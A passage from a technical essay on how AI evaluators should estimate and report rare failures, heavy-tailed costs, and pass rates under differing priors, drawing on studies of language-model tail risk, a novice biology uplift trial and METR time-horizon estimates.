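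The ten costs can give a lower bound on the mean. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative cost is at least *c* times its mean is no more than 1/c. The chance that all ten costs are that large is at most 1/c¹⁰, which is 5% when *c* is 1.35. The mean is therefore at least the smallest cost divided by 1.35, with 95% confidence. For the invented log, this bound is about £1,500, which is correct but too low to be useful.

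A cap also makes a loose upper bound possible. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any distribution between zero and *K*, adds 0.39*K* to the average of ten costs. With a cap of £1 million, the 95% upper bound for the invented log is £417,000, about 14 times the observed average.

Quantiles don't have this problem, because a rare huge cost barely moves them. The chance that all ten costs fall below the 74th percentile is 0.74¹⁰, or 5%, so the largest of ten is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 74th percentile for any distribution. Bounding the 90th percentile this way takes 29 costs, and bounding the 99th takes 299. To bound a higher quantile than the sample size allows, the evaluator has to rely on a tail model.

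### Weitzman's argument and the replies

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar infinity when he studied climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), he argues that uncertainty about a model's parameters fattens the tail of its predictions, and that Bayesian learning does not remove this effect.

Suppose, for example, that the logarithms of the losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean loss is finite for any fixed σ. Now suppose that σ and the centre of the distribution are both unknown. The centre has a flat prior, and σ has a prior proportional to 1/σ, which gives equal weight to every doubling of σ. After ten losses, the predictive distribution of the log loss is a Student *t* distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The probability of a value more than six scale units above the centre is about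 one in 10,000, compared with one in a billion under a normal distribution. The *t* distribution's tail falls as a power of the log loss, but the loss grows exponentially with the log loss. The predictive mean loss is therefore infinite, however many losses the evaluator has observed.

In Weitzman's version, the uncertain quantity is future consumption. He assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The possibility of near-zero consumption then dominates the calculation, and society should be willing to pay almost anything today to avoid it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

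William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the infinity disappears. Robert Pindyck similarly argued that if the value of extra consumption has a ceiling, a fat tail doesn't always justify more precaution than a thin one.

Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. He had already stated the main idea in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman, 2007), which is that the core problem is how hard it is to learn about extreme outcomes from finite data alone.

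Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the formula, and an evaluator shouldn't report an infinite expected loss as a finding. But removing the infinity requires a cap or an equivalent limit, and the answer then depends on the limit chosen. In the Pareto example, raising the cap increases the mean from 2.5u to 136u with no change in the data. This sensitivity is the part of Weitzman's argument that still holds, and it is a good reason to prefer measures that don't need a cap.

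### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Recent forecasts for language models mostly avoid means of unlimited losses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that query shows an unwanted behaviour. It then forecasts three quantities that match measures in the list above:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries. The forecast is a quantile, the level that one query in *n* exceeds.
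- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a fixed level, so it is an exceedance probability.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted response when each of *n* queries gets one response. If query *i* has elicitation probability pᵢ, this is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

The method converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p), and extends a straight line through the ten highest scores. For the first two measures, the researchers made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. They checked the worst-query forecasts against held-out sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries and compared the method with a log-normal fit to all the scores. The table gives the average error, in powers of ten, on requests for dangerous information.

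| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of 250. The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%, and underestimates give false reassurance. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the typical forecast was much better than the average error suggests, and the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

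Forecasts were closer on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.06 for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The probabilities in this test were much larger, which left less room for error on this scale.

The published method gives no uncertainty range, but an evaluator could add one with the Pareto posterior. The method assumes that high scores have an exponential tail, as the logarithms of Pareto costs do. The evaluator can therefore replace log(x/u) with the amounts by which the ten highest scores exceed the eleventh, and the same gamma posterior follows.

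Such a range would still assume that the straight line continues. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

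Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three main parts. Random noise in the highest scores usually pushes the forecast up. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. A rare kind of input missing from the test pushes it down, for the same reason that a mean can't be bounded from above without assumptions. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, a test of 1,000 prompts misses that kind 90% of the time, but a million uses include about 100 such prompts. They propose fine-tuning the model until its tail follows the line, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Fine-tuning helps only if the training inputs include the risky kinds.

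### Which inputs a probability refers to

The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* apply to queries that another language model wrote. The test queries and the held-out queries came from the same source, so the errors above don't reflect any difference between test inputs and real ones. Other studies from 2026 define their probabilities over quite different inputs.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful response to a fixed query, so their estimates reflect only the randomness in a model's responses. They sample from an altered model that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using a tenth to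 a twentieth as many responses. Direct sampling used 10,000 responses per query, so it can't confirm their smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

In their results, the risk depended heavily on the number of uses. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once. After 10,000 responses per query, it had given at least one harmful response to 74% of them. The risk also depended heavily on the wording of the query. For one query, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in 8 million, but it rose to 28% for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings. The probability for one fixed query is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many users ask the same thing in their own words.

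Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case over new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful response is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* queries has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of 7,725 reworded queries and found that it predicted the other 70% well. Since the set contains 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, a random split puts versions of nearly every query on both sides. The test therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings, but not for new subjects.

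Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance that a response is extremely long or repetitive. They generate prompts as random strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" model. To estimate the probability of rare events, they multiply a series of larger conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a response passes one length and the chance that it passes a greater length given that it passed the first.

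With the same surrogate, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open-weight models. Changing the surrogate also changed the results greatly. For one Nvidia model, the probability was 55% with prompts from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts from another model's. Eshra and colleagues state that these probabilities are reference measures for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Multiplying the 1.3% estimate for GPT-5.4 by the number of real prompts would therefore not predict the number of runaway responses.

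In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used inputs much closer to deployment. They took conversations that users had with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so the rates apply to that filtered traffic.

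Across 60 comparisons, the logarithms of predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. A harder test compares the simulation with the assumption that each rate stays as it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but not better on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of these. The largest error was a factor of 21, for a behaviour that the simulation predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 and that occurred at 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model.

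To compare rates when a count is zero, they replace the observed rate, *K* cases in *N* conversations, with (K + ½)/(N + 1), the posterior mean under the Beta(½, ½) prior. This keeps the ratios finite, but it can't reveal failures that the simulation never produced. They point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance of missing it is about 90%).

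### What to publish

With ten costs above a threshold, the evaluator should mainly report the probabilities of exceeding two or three levels that matter to the decision, such as the size of an insurance policy or of a company's reserves. The evaluator should choose these levels before seeing the data and give each probability with its interval. A quantile suits readers who need to know how much money to set aside.

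Some decisions, such as pricing insurance, require an expected cost. In these cases, the evaluator should report a capped mean or a capped expected shortfall, state the cap, justify it, and give the result for a second cap.

When a single failure would be unacceptable, the most direct measure is the probability of at least one failure in *n* uses, provided the report states *n*. Once that probability is close to 100%, the expected number of failures, *n* times θ, is more useful. For language models, the report should also state where the inputs came from and whether the probability covers variation between inputs, between responses to one input, or both.

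## Reporting to readers who start from different beliefs

An evaluator who uses a default prior leaves out what individual readers know. One reader may have watched similar models fail on similar networks, and another may have seen them succeed. D'Agostini uses the example of a thermometer in *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* to explain why such differences are legitimate. Someone in the room can predict the temperature it shows better than a distant author can, so the two should assign different probabilities to the same value. A report can serve both readers if it lets them replace its prior with their own.

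### Replacing the prior for a pass rate

For independent pass/fail attempts, a reader needs only the counts to update their own prior. A Beta(a, b) prior acts like *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures, which the reader adds to the real ones. The table shows the results for AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts. The sceptic here has a stronger prior than the earlier sceptic, equivalent to 20 attempts.

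| Prior | Posterior | Mean | 95% interval | Chance that θ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, Beta(1, 19) | Beta(4, 26) | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.27 | 1 in 131,000 |
| Reference, Beta(½, ½) | Beta(3.5, 7.5) | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.61 | 10% |
| Optimist, Beta(8, 2) | Beta(11, 9) | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.76 | 68% |

Readers have to add their imaginary attempts to the raw counts, not to the published posterior, which already contains a prior. If the report had used the optimist's prior and the sceptic added 1 and 19 to its posterior, the result would be Beta(12, 28), with a mean of 0.30 instead of the correct 0.13. With the reference prior, the same mistake gives 0.145, which is closer because that prior adds only one imaginary attempt.

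The counts also let readers check their own priors. Three or more successes had a 3.3% chance under the sceptic's prior, and three or fewer had a 1.5% chance under the optimist's. Both readers therefore have reason to ask whether their priors were too confident.

More attempts bring the readers together at a predictable rate. Suppose two priors have different means, *m* and m′, but the same weight of κ attempts. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, show that after *n* attempts the gap between the two estimates is

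κ/(κ + n) × |m − m′|

If two readers' priors each carry as much weight as 20 attempts, ten real attempts still leave two thirds of the original gap between their estimates. Reducing the gap to a tenth takes 180 real attempts in total.

### What the counts leave out

The counts are enough only if the reader accepts the report's description of how they arose. Lehmann (1989), in *A Decision-Analytic Model for Using Scientific Data*, separates the quantity a reader cares about from the quantity a study actually measured, and links them with bias parameters that have priors of their own. His main example is a Swedish trial of a heart drug in which 19% of patients stopped taking their assigned treatment. If φ is the share who stopped, the death rate in the drug group is

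(1 − φ) × (rate with the drug) + φ × (rate without it)

so a comparison of the two groups understates the drug's effect.

The same correction works for an evaluation. Suppose the model loses access to its tools in a fifth of attempts and cannot succeed in those attempts. The observed success rate then estimates 0.8θ, so 3 successes in 10 attempts give an estimate of about 0.38 for θ. A reader can make this correction only if the report mentions the fault and how often it occurred.

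Lehmann also notes that whether a summary keeps all the relevant information depends on the reader's model. "3 of 10" is a complete summary if the attempts are independent and share one success rate, but a reader who suspects that later attempts benefited from something left over from earlier ones needs the results in order. For the same reason, the stopping rule and the number of runs per task belong in the report even when the evaluator doesn't use them in their own analysis.

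### A trial with a prior that is hard to remove

Published results often come as an estimate from a complicated model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had the internet alone. They worked on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

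Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few completions, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks after seeing the data. It estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.)

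Readers of this trial started with different expectations. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with language models and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. A sceptic might expect a ratio near 1.

To update such beliefs approximately, we can work with the logarithm of the ratio and treat everything as normal. The published interval runs from −0.30 to 0.96 on the log scale, so its centre is *y* = 0.33 and its standard deviation is *v* = 1.26/3.92 = 0.32. If the reader's prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the posterior mean is

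(m/s² + y/v²) / (1/s² + 1/v²)

The table uses one reader whose prior is centred on no effect (m = 0, s = 0.2) and another whose prior is centred on a doubling (m = 0.69, s = 0.35).

| Reader | Ratio before the trial | After the pooled estimate of 1.42 | After the core-task result of 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no effect | 1.0 (0.68 to 1.5) | 1.10 (0.79 to 1.5) | 0.98 (0.67 to 1.4) |
| Expects a doubling | 2.0 (1.0 to 4.0) | 1.64 (1.0 to 2.6) | 1.59 (0.88 to 2.9) |

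The last column is easier to defend because the confidence interval for the core tasks involves no prior, which leaves the reader's prior as the only one in the calculation. The normal approximation is crude with four and five completions, but the counts are public, so a careful reader can use the exact binomial likelihoods with an additional prior on the baseline rate.

The middle column treats a posterior as a likelihood, which is valid only if the authors' own prior had almost no influence or the reader can remove it. The paper calls its priors "weakly informative" but doesn't give their values in the main text. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior on the log ratio was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. It would have pulled the published estimate towards 1. Removing that pull would raise the estimate for the reader who expects a doubling from 1.64 to 1.90. If the standard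 deviation was 1, the estimate would rise only to 1.69.

Removing one normal prior this way is simple, but the real model has several priors, including one for how much the effect varies between tasks. Five tasks provide little information about that variation, so its prior could considerably change the estimate for a hypothetical sixth task. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code, so readers can change the priors and refit the model. They also compared four versions of the model and got broadly similar pooled estimates, but that comparison tests the model's structure more than its priors.

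The two results also measure different things. The pooled estimate uses data from tasks such as pipetting and cell culture, where the language-model group did somewhat better. The pooled model gives 1.32 for the core sequence, even though the raw ratio is below 1. The 1.42 is not a suitable estimate for readers worried about complete workflows.

Neither figure describes the models of late 2026, because the participants used models from mid-2025. A reader can account for this difference with one of Lehmann's bias parameters. If the sceptic thinks the log ratio for current models could differ from the trial's by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the sceptic's interval widens from 0.79–1.5 to 0.39–3.1. A mean above 0 would be easy to justify, because newer models are stronger.

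Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually draw error bars of one standard error, often without a label. A reader who has only the chart and mistakes such a bar for a 95% interval will give the data almost four times their proper weight. For the pooled trial estimate, that mistake would move the sceptic to 1.22 instead of 1.10.

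### Publishing the likelihood

The economist Clifford Hildreth wrote in 1963 about statisticians who report to "remote clients", readers whose priors they will never learn. One option he considered was to publish the likelihood. For a result such as 3 of 10, the counts are enough for readers to calculate it. For a more complex statistical model, the evaluator can publish the data and code.

D'Agostini, in *Overcoming priors anxiety*, recommends a version that readers can interpret by eye. He divides the likelihood at each possible rate by its value where the experiment can no longer detect anything. For 300 runs with no failure, the natural comparison is a failure rate of zero, which gives

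R(θ) = (1 − θ)³⁰⁰

| Failure rate θ | R(θ) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 |

Where R is close to 1, the test barely changes a reader's relative beliefs. The table shows that 300 runs are strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost none against 1 in 10,000. Readers can multiply the R values from independent tests of the same rate, which they can't do with posteriors. D'Agostini allows a conventional limit, such as the rate at which R falls to 0.05, provided nobody calls it a 95% probability limit. For 300 runs this rate is 0.99%, the same as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

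Many readers can't turn a reported likelihood into a decision. The statistician James Dickey argued in 1973 that a report should show how the conclusion changes with the prior, which spares readers the calculation.

### A table of named priors

David Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed a practical form of this for clinical trials in the 1990s. Their reports show the posterior under several priors, including a sceptical one and an enthusiastic one. The sceptical prior centres on no effect and gives the hoped-for effect a small chance, such as 5%. The enthusiastic prior centres on the hoped-for effect and gives "no benefit" the same small chance. If a sceptic is convinced by the results that a treatment works, most other people should be too.

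Spiegelhalter's rule protects against priors that are more extreme than they look. The sceptic's prior in the novice trial has a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a doubling or more only a one in 3,800 chance. If doubling is the effect of concern, the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.42 for both readers. Using the pooled estimate as before, the sceptic's estimate becomes 1.23 and the enthusiast's 1.59, which are closer together than the estimates for the readers in the table above.

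A table of named priors is easy to read, but the evaluator chooses whose priors it includes. Two moderate priors can make a result look stable even when readers' beliefs differ far more than those priors do. Kass and Wasserman gave this warning about comparing default priors. Evaluators should set the priors before testing and take them from documented views where they can. Hong and colleagues, for example, can attribute the forecasts of 12% and 27% to the people who made them.

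### Bounds over many priors

Instead of choosing a few priors, the evaluator can report the range of answers across a whole class of them. Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, fixes the weight of the prior at *s* imaginary attempts and lets its mean take any value. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the posterior mean lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s)

For 3 of 10 and s = 2, the range is 0.25 to 0.42. It doesn't depend on how many categories a rubric has, so it avoids the problem that splitting categories caused for the default priors. If none of ten responses contains dangerous advice, the chance that the next one does is between 0 and 17%, whether the rubric has two categories or fifty.

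But the class may exclude readers it is meant to cover. The sceptic at 0.13 and the optimist at 0.55 both fall outside the range for 3 of 10 because their priors carry the weight of 20 and 10 attempts, respectively. Allowing a weight of 20 would include them but widen the range to 0.10–0.77, which is nearly useless. The range depends heavily on the weight *s*, so this method replaces a dispute about the prior's mean with one about its weight.

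Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by software-safety researchers including Peter Bishop and Bev Littlewood, requires only a partial statement of a reader's prior beliefs. For example, a reader might be 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 but unwilling to say more. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

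After 300 clean runs, the worst prior for the claim "the failure rate is below 1%" puts 90% of its probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10% just above 1%. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds 1% is therefore at most

0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰)

or about 0.6%. A similar calculation limits the chance that the next run fails to one in 4,300. These are useful bounds from a modest statement.

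For the same reader, the chance that none of a million further runs fails can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the prior. (The two default priors already differed by a factor of 58 on this question.) A range this wide is appropriate, since 300 runs can't settle the matter, but a developer who needs to make a decision will have to find a stronger reason to believe that the failure rate is very low.

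### What a report is for

In *A Model of Scientific Communication*, the economists Andrews and Shapiro (2022) ask more generally what an analyst should report to an audience whose members have different beliefs or goals. They compare their theory with the classical theory of statistics, in which the analyst's estimate is also the decision. Their example of the classical case is an analyst working for a firm that has to set a price. They find settings in which the two theories recommend different reports, and in which theirs seems closer to what scientists do.

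Suppose everyone reading the novice trial agrees that language models can't make novices less successful. Someone who has to name a single ratio should then raise the observed 0.79 to 1. But if the report gives only 1, readers can't tell whether the observed ratio was 0.79 or 0.3, and 0.3 would be stronger evidence against a doubling. It is better to report 0.79 and let readers apply the limit of 1 themselves.

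In *Learning What to Learn*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025) extend this to choosing an experiment when readers will combine the new data with older evidence that may be biased. For each possible limit on the bias, they divide a design's error by the lowest error achievable by someone who knew that limit. They then choose the design whose largest ratio is smallest. Suppose design A has an error of 1 for readers who trust the older evidence and 9 for readers who distrust it, while design B has errors of 2 and 3. A's error is three times the best available for distrustful readers, and B's is twice the best available for trusting readers, so B is the safer choice. An evaluator with money for one more test could use the same reasoning to decide between repeating a simulation and checking whether it resembles deployment.

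Neither theory tells the evaluator which prior to use for the headline. They are better at explaining why the headline shouldn't replace the data.

### Disagreement about a heavy tail

All these methods work less well when the data are heavy-tailed. In the earlier Pareto example, with ten costs above a threshold *u* and S = 5, the likelihood for the tail exponent is proportional to α¹⁰e^(−5α). A reader whose prior is a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b* therefore adds *a* to the number of costs, ten, and *b* to S, much as a reader of a pass rate adds prior successes and failures to the observed ones.

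Suppose one reader expects a tail exponent near 1, based on experience with cyber losses, and uses a prior with a = 10 and b = 10. Another reader expects an exponent near 4, because contracts limit most losses, and uses a = 10 and b = 2.5. Each prior carries as much weight as ten observed costs.

| Prior | Cost above 10u | Above 100u | Above 1,000u | Chance of infinite mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
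| Expects a heavy tail | 5.7% | 0.47% | 0.051% | 12% |
| Reference, 1/α | 2.3% | 0.15% | 0.017% | 3% |
| Expects a lighter tail | 0.47% | 0.007% | 0.0002% | 0.01% |

The readers differ by a factor of 12 at 10u, 68 at 100u and 240 at 1,000u. Before seeing the costs, they differed by a factor of about 780 at 100u, so the data brought them closer. They would need about 180 costs like these to come within a factor of two at 100u. The sceptic and the optimist about AISI's test would need only about 35 attempts, if the success rate stayed at 30%.

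Publishing the likelihood still works, but the number of costs and *S* are sufficient only for readers who accept a Pareto tail. Someone who prefers the generalised Pareto distribution needs all ten costs. A table of named priors also works, provided that it includes the prior of someone who expects a very heavy tail, which will rightly make the table look alarming.

Bounds do worst because they are uninformative unless the evaluator limits α using information from outside the data. If a gamma prior on α has the weight of two observed costs and no limit on its mean, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding 100u is 100%, because the class includes priors with α close to zero. The upper bound is also 100% for a conservative reader who specifies only 90% confidence that α is above 1.5. If the prior mean must lie between 0.5 and 4, the same prior weight gives a range from 0.07% to 0.7%.

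For heavy tails, I would publish the costs and a table of named priors, and use bounds only where the tail has a documented limit.

### The case against a neutral summary

D'Agostini objects to giving default priors any special authority. He agrees that a minimally informative prior is reasonable in principle, but says that real measurements almost never start from such ignorance. In one example, two measurements of a page differ by 0.3 mm. The standard prior for an unknown spread, 1/σ, gives a 99.9% interval that extends about 9.5 cm either side of the average, which he says any carpenter would laugh at.

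If two runs of a benchmark score 61% and 63%, the 1/σ prior gives a 95% interval of 49% to 75% for the long-run average. An evaluator who has seen dozens of similar benchmarks move by about a point between runs has good reason to reject that interval as too wide.

In his second example, a physicist who runs a small detector for a day and sees no magnetic monopoles can use a uniform prior to report a 95% upper limit of three per square metre per day. Taken literally, this leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. The physicist would never bet on a higher rate at those odds, knowing that far larger detectors have run for years and found nothing convincing.

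Andrew Gelman has made a related argument for weakly informative priors, which rule out absurd values while constraining plausible ones only weakly. In the novice trial, for example, a flat prior on the log ratio combined with the core-task result leaves about an 8% chance that access to language models cuts completion by more than two thirds. Few readers would think so large a drop that likely, since participants could ignore the models and use the internet.

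These objections are strongest when observations are very few and outside knowledge is solid. It is less clear that evaluators can find priors that improve on a default. Ergun and colleagues tried to predict an AI system's performance on a new benchmark using up to 31 of its results on that benchmark. They based the prior mean on public evaluations of the same model, or on a general average when there were too few such evaluations, and gave it the weight of two observations. The public data contained about 17.7 million responses.

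They scored predictions by squared error, averaged over six sample sizes from 0 to 31 results. In a competition, their method scored 0.188, 24.6% better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. That comparison overstates the value of the public results, because the constant prediction isn't updated on the new ones. In their own tests on 79 pairs of system and benchmark, they also ran the same updating from a uniform prior, which has a mean of 0.5. This scored 0.1996, slightly better than the 0.2003 from using a prior mean based on public results.

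The public results did not improve the average prediction in this test. With no results from the new benchmark, predictions based on them were slightly worse than guessing 50%. One likely reason is that 46 of the 79 pairs had to use the general average, which was 0.507 for the final version, almost the same as the uniform prior's mean. Benchmarks also differ greatly in difficulty, so a model's average on other benchmarks is weak evidence about its score on a new one. The team had reused these pairs during development, which makes the tiny difference between the scores even less meaningful.

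The weight of the prior mattered more. With the same public means, a prior worth 32 observations scored 0.229, much worse than one worth two. A prior with a mean of 0.1, also worth two observations, scored 0.242. These results support using weak priors when the outside evidence is only loosely related to the test. They don't show that an earlier version's results on the same task would be unhelpful.

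D'Agostini's practical advice is also milder than his criticism suggests. For routine measurements, he starts with a uniform prior and builds a more careful one only if the answer seems wrong. For results at the limit of what an experiment can detect, he prefers to publish the likelihood, but recommends the uniform prior if someone insists on a probability. An evaluator can follow nearly all of this by publishing the counts, a default analysis and, where good outside evidence exists, a separate analysis with an informative prior and its source. The informative analysis might be the better guide to a decision, but readers should be able to see how much of its result came from the new test.

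### When the model moves the figure

Replacing the prior doesn't help if readers disagree about another part of the model. The research organisation METR publishes a widely quoted figure called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR calculates it by fitting a curve for the chance of success against task length. Arawjo praises METR for labelling its error bars as 95% confidence intervals, which he found nobody else doing.

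In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In March, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* accompanied a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower the estimate from 320 minutes to 256, even though the system's behavior had not changed.

The 50% horizon can be sensitive to how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of two-hour tasks, which is log-odds of 0.85, and few longer tasks are available. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 for each doubling of task length, the horizon is 5.3 hours. If they fall by 0.5, it is 6.5 hours, or 22% longer. There are too few long tasks to tell which rate is right.

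A reader who has only the horizon and its interval can't undo a choice like that, because fitting another curve requires the length and result of each task. When a reasonable alternative model noticeably changes the main figure, the evaluator should publish both figures. The evaluator should also keep the old value visible after a correction.

### A model report

A report on ten attempts at a simulated network attack could use the following wording, if the design matches what it describes:

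> The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. We fixed the number of attempts in advance and started each one from a fresh copy of the same network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Using a Beta(½, ½) prior, we estimate a success rate of 32%, with a 95% credible interval from 9% to 61%. Readers can add their own prior to the 3 successes and 7 failures, not to our estimate. A sceptic whose prior is equivalent to 1 success in 20 attempts would get 13%, and an optimist whose prior is equivalent to 8 in 10 would get 55%. The result applies to this network, which had no active defenders.

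AAIMES Network advises evaluators to state any conflict of interest and to withhold material that could help attackers or end up in training data. Counts rarely need to be withheld for these reasons, so an evaluator can usually publish them even when the tasks have to stay private. The table lists what a report should contain for a pass rate and for heavy-tailed costs.

| Item | Pass rate | Costs above a threshold |
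|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 successes, 7 failures, in order | All ten costs, the threshold *u* and the number of incidents below it |
| Design | Task, token limit, stopping rule, faults | How incidents enter the log, the period covered, any rounding |
| Model | Independent attempts with one success rate | Pareto tail, with a generalised Pareto fit as a check |
| Report's prior | Beta(½, ½) | 1/α |
| Main figure | 32% | 0.15% chance that a cost above *u* exceeds 100u |
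| 95% interval | 9% to 61% | 1 in 7 million to 1.2% |
| Range over named priors | 13% to 55% | 0.007% to 0.47% |
| How to use another prior | Add imaginary successes and failures to the counts | Add *a* to the number of costs and *b* to *S* |
| Limits | One network, no defenders | Future incidents may differ from those in the log |
| Interests | Who paid for the test and who built the model | Who kept the log and who bears the costs |
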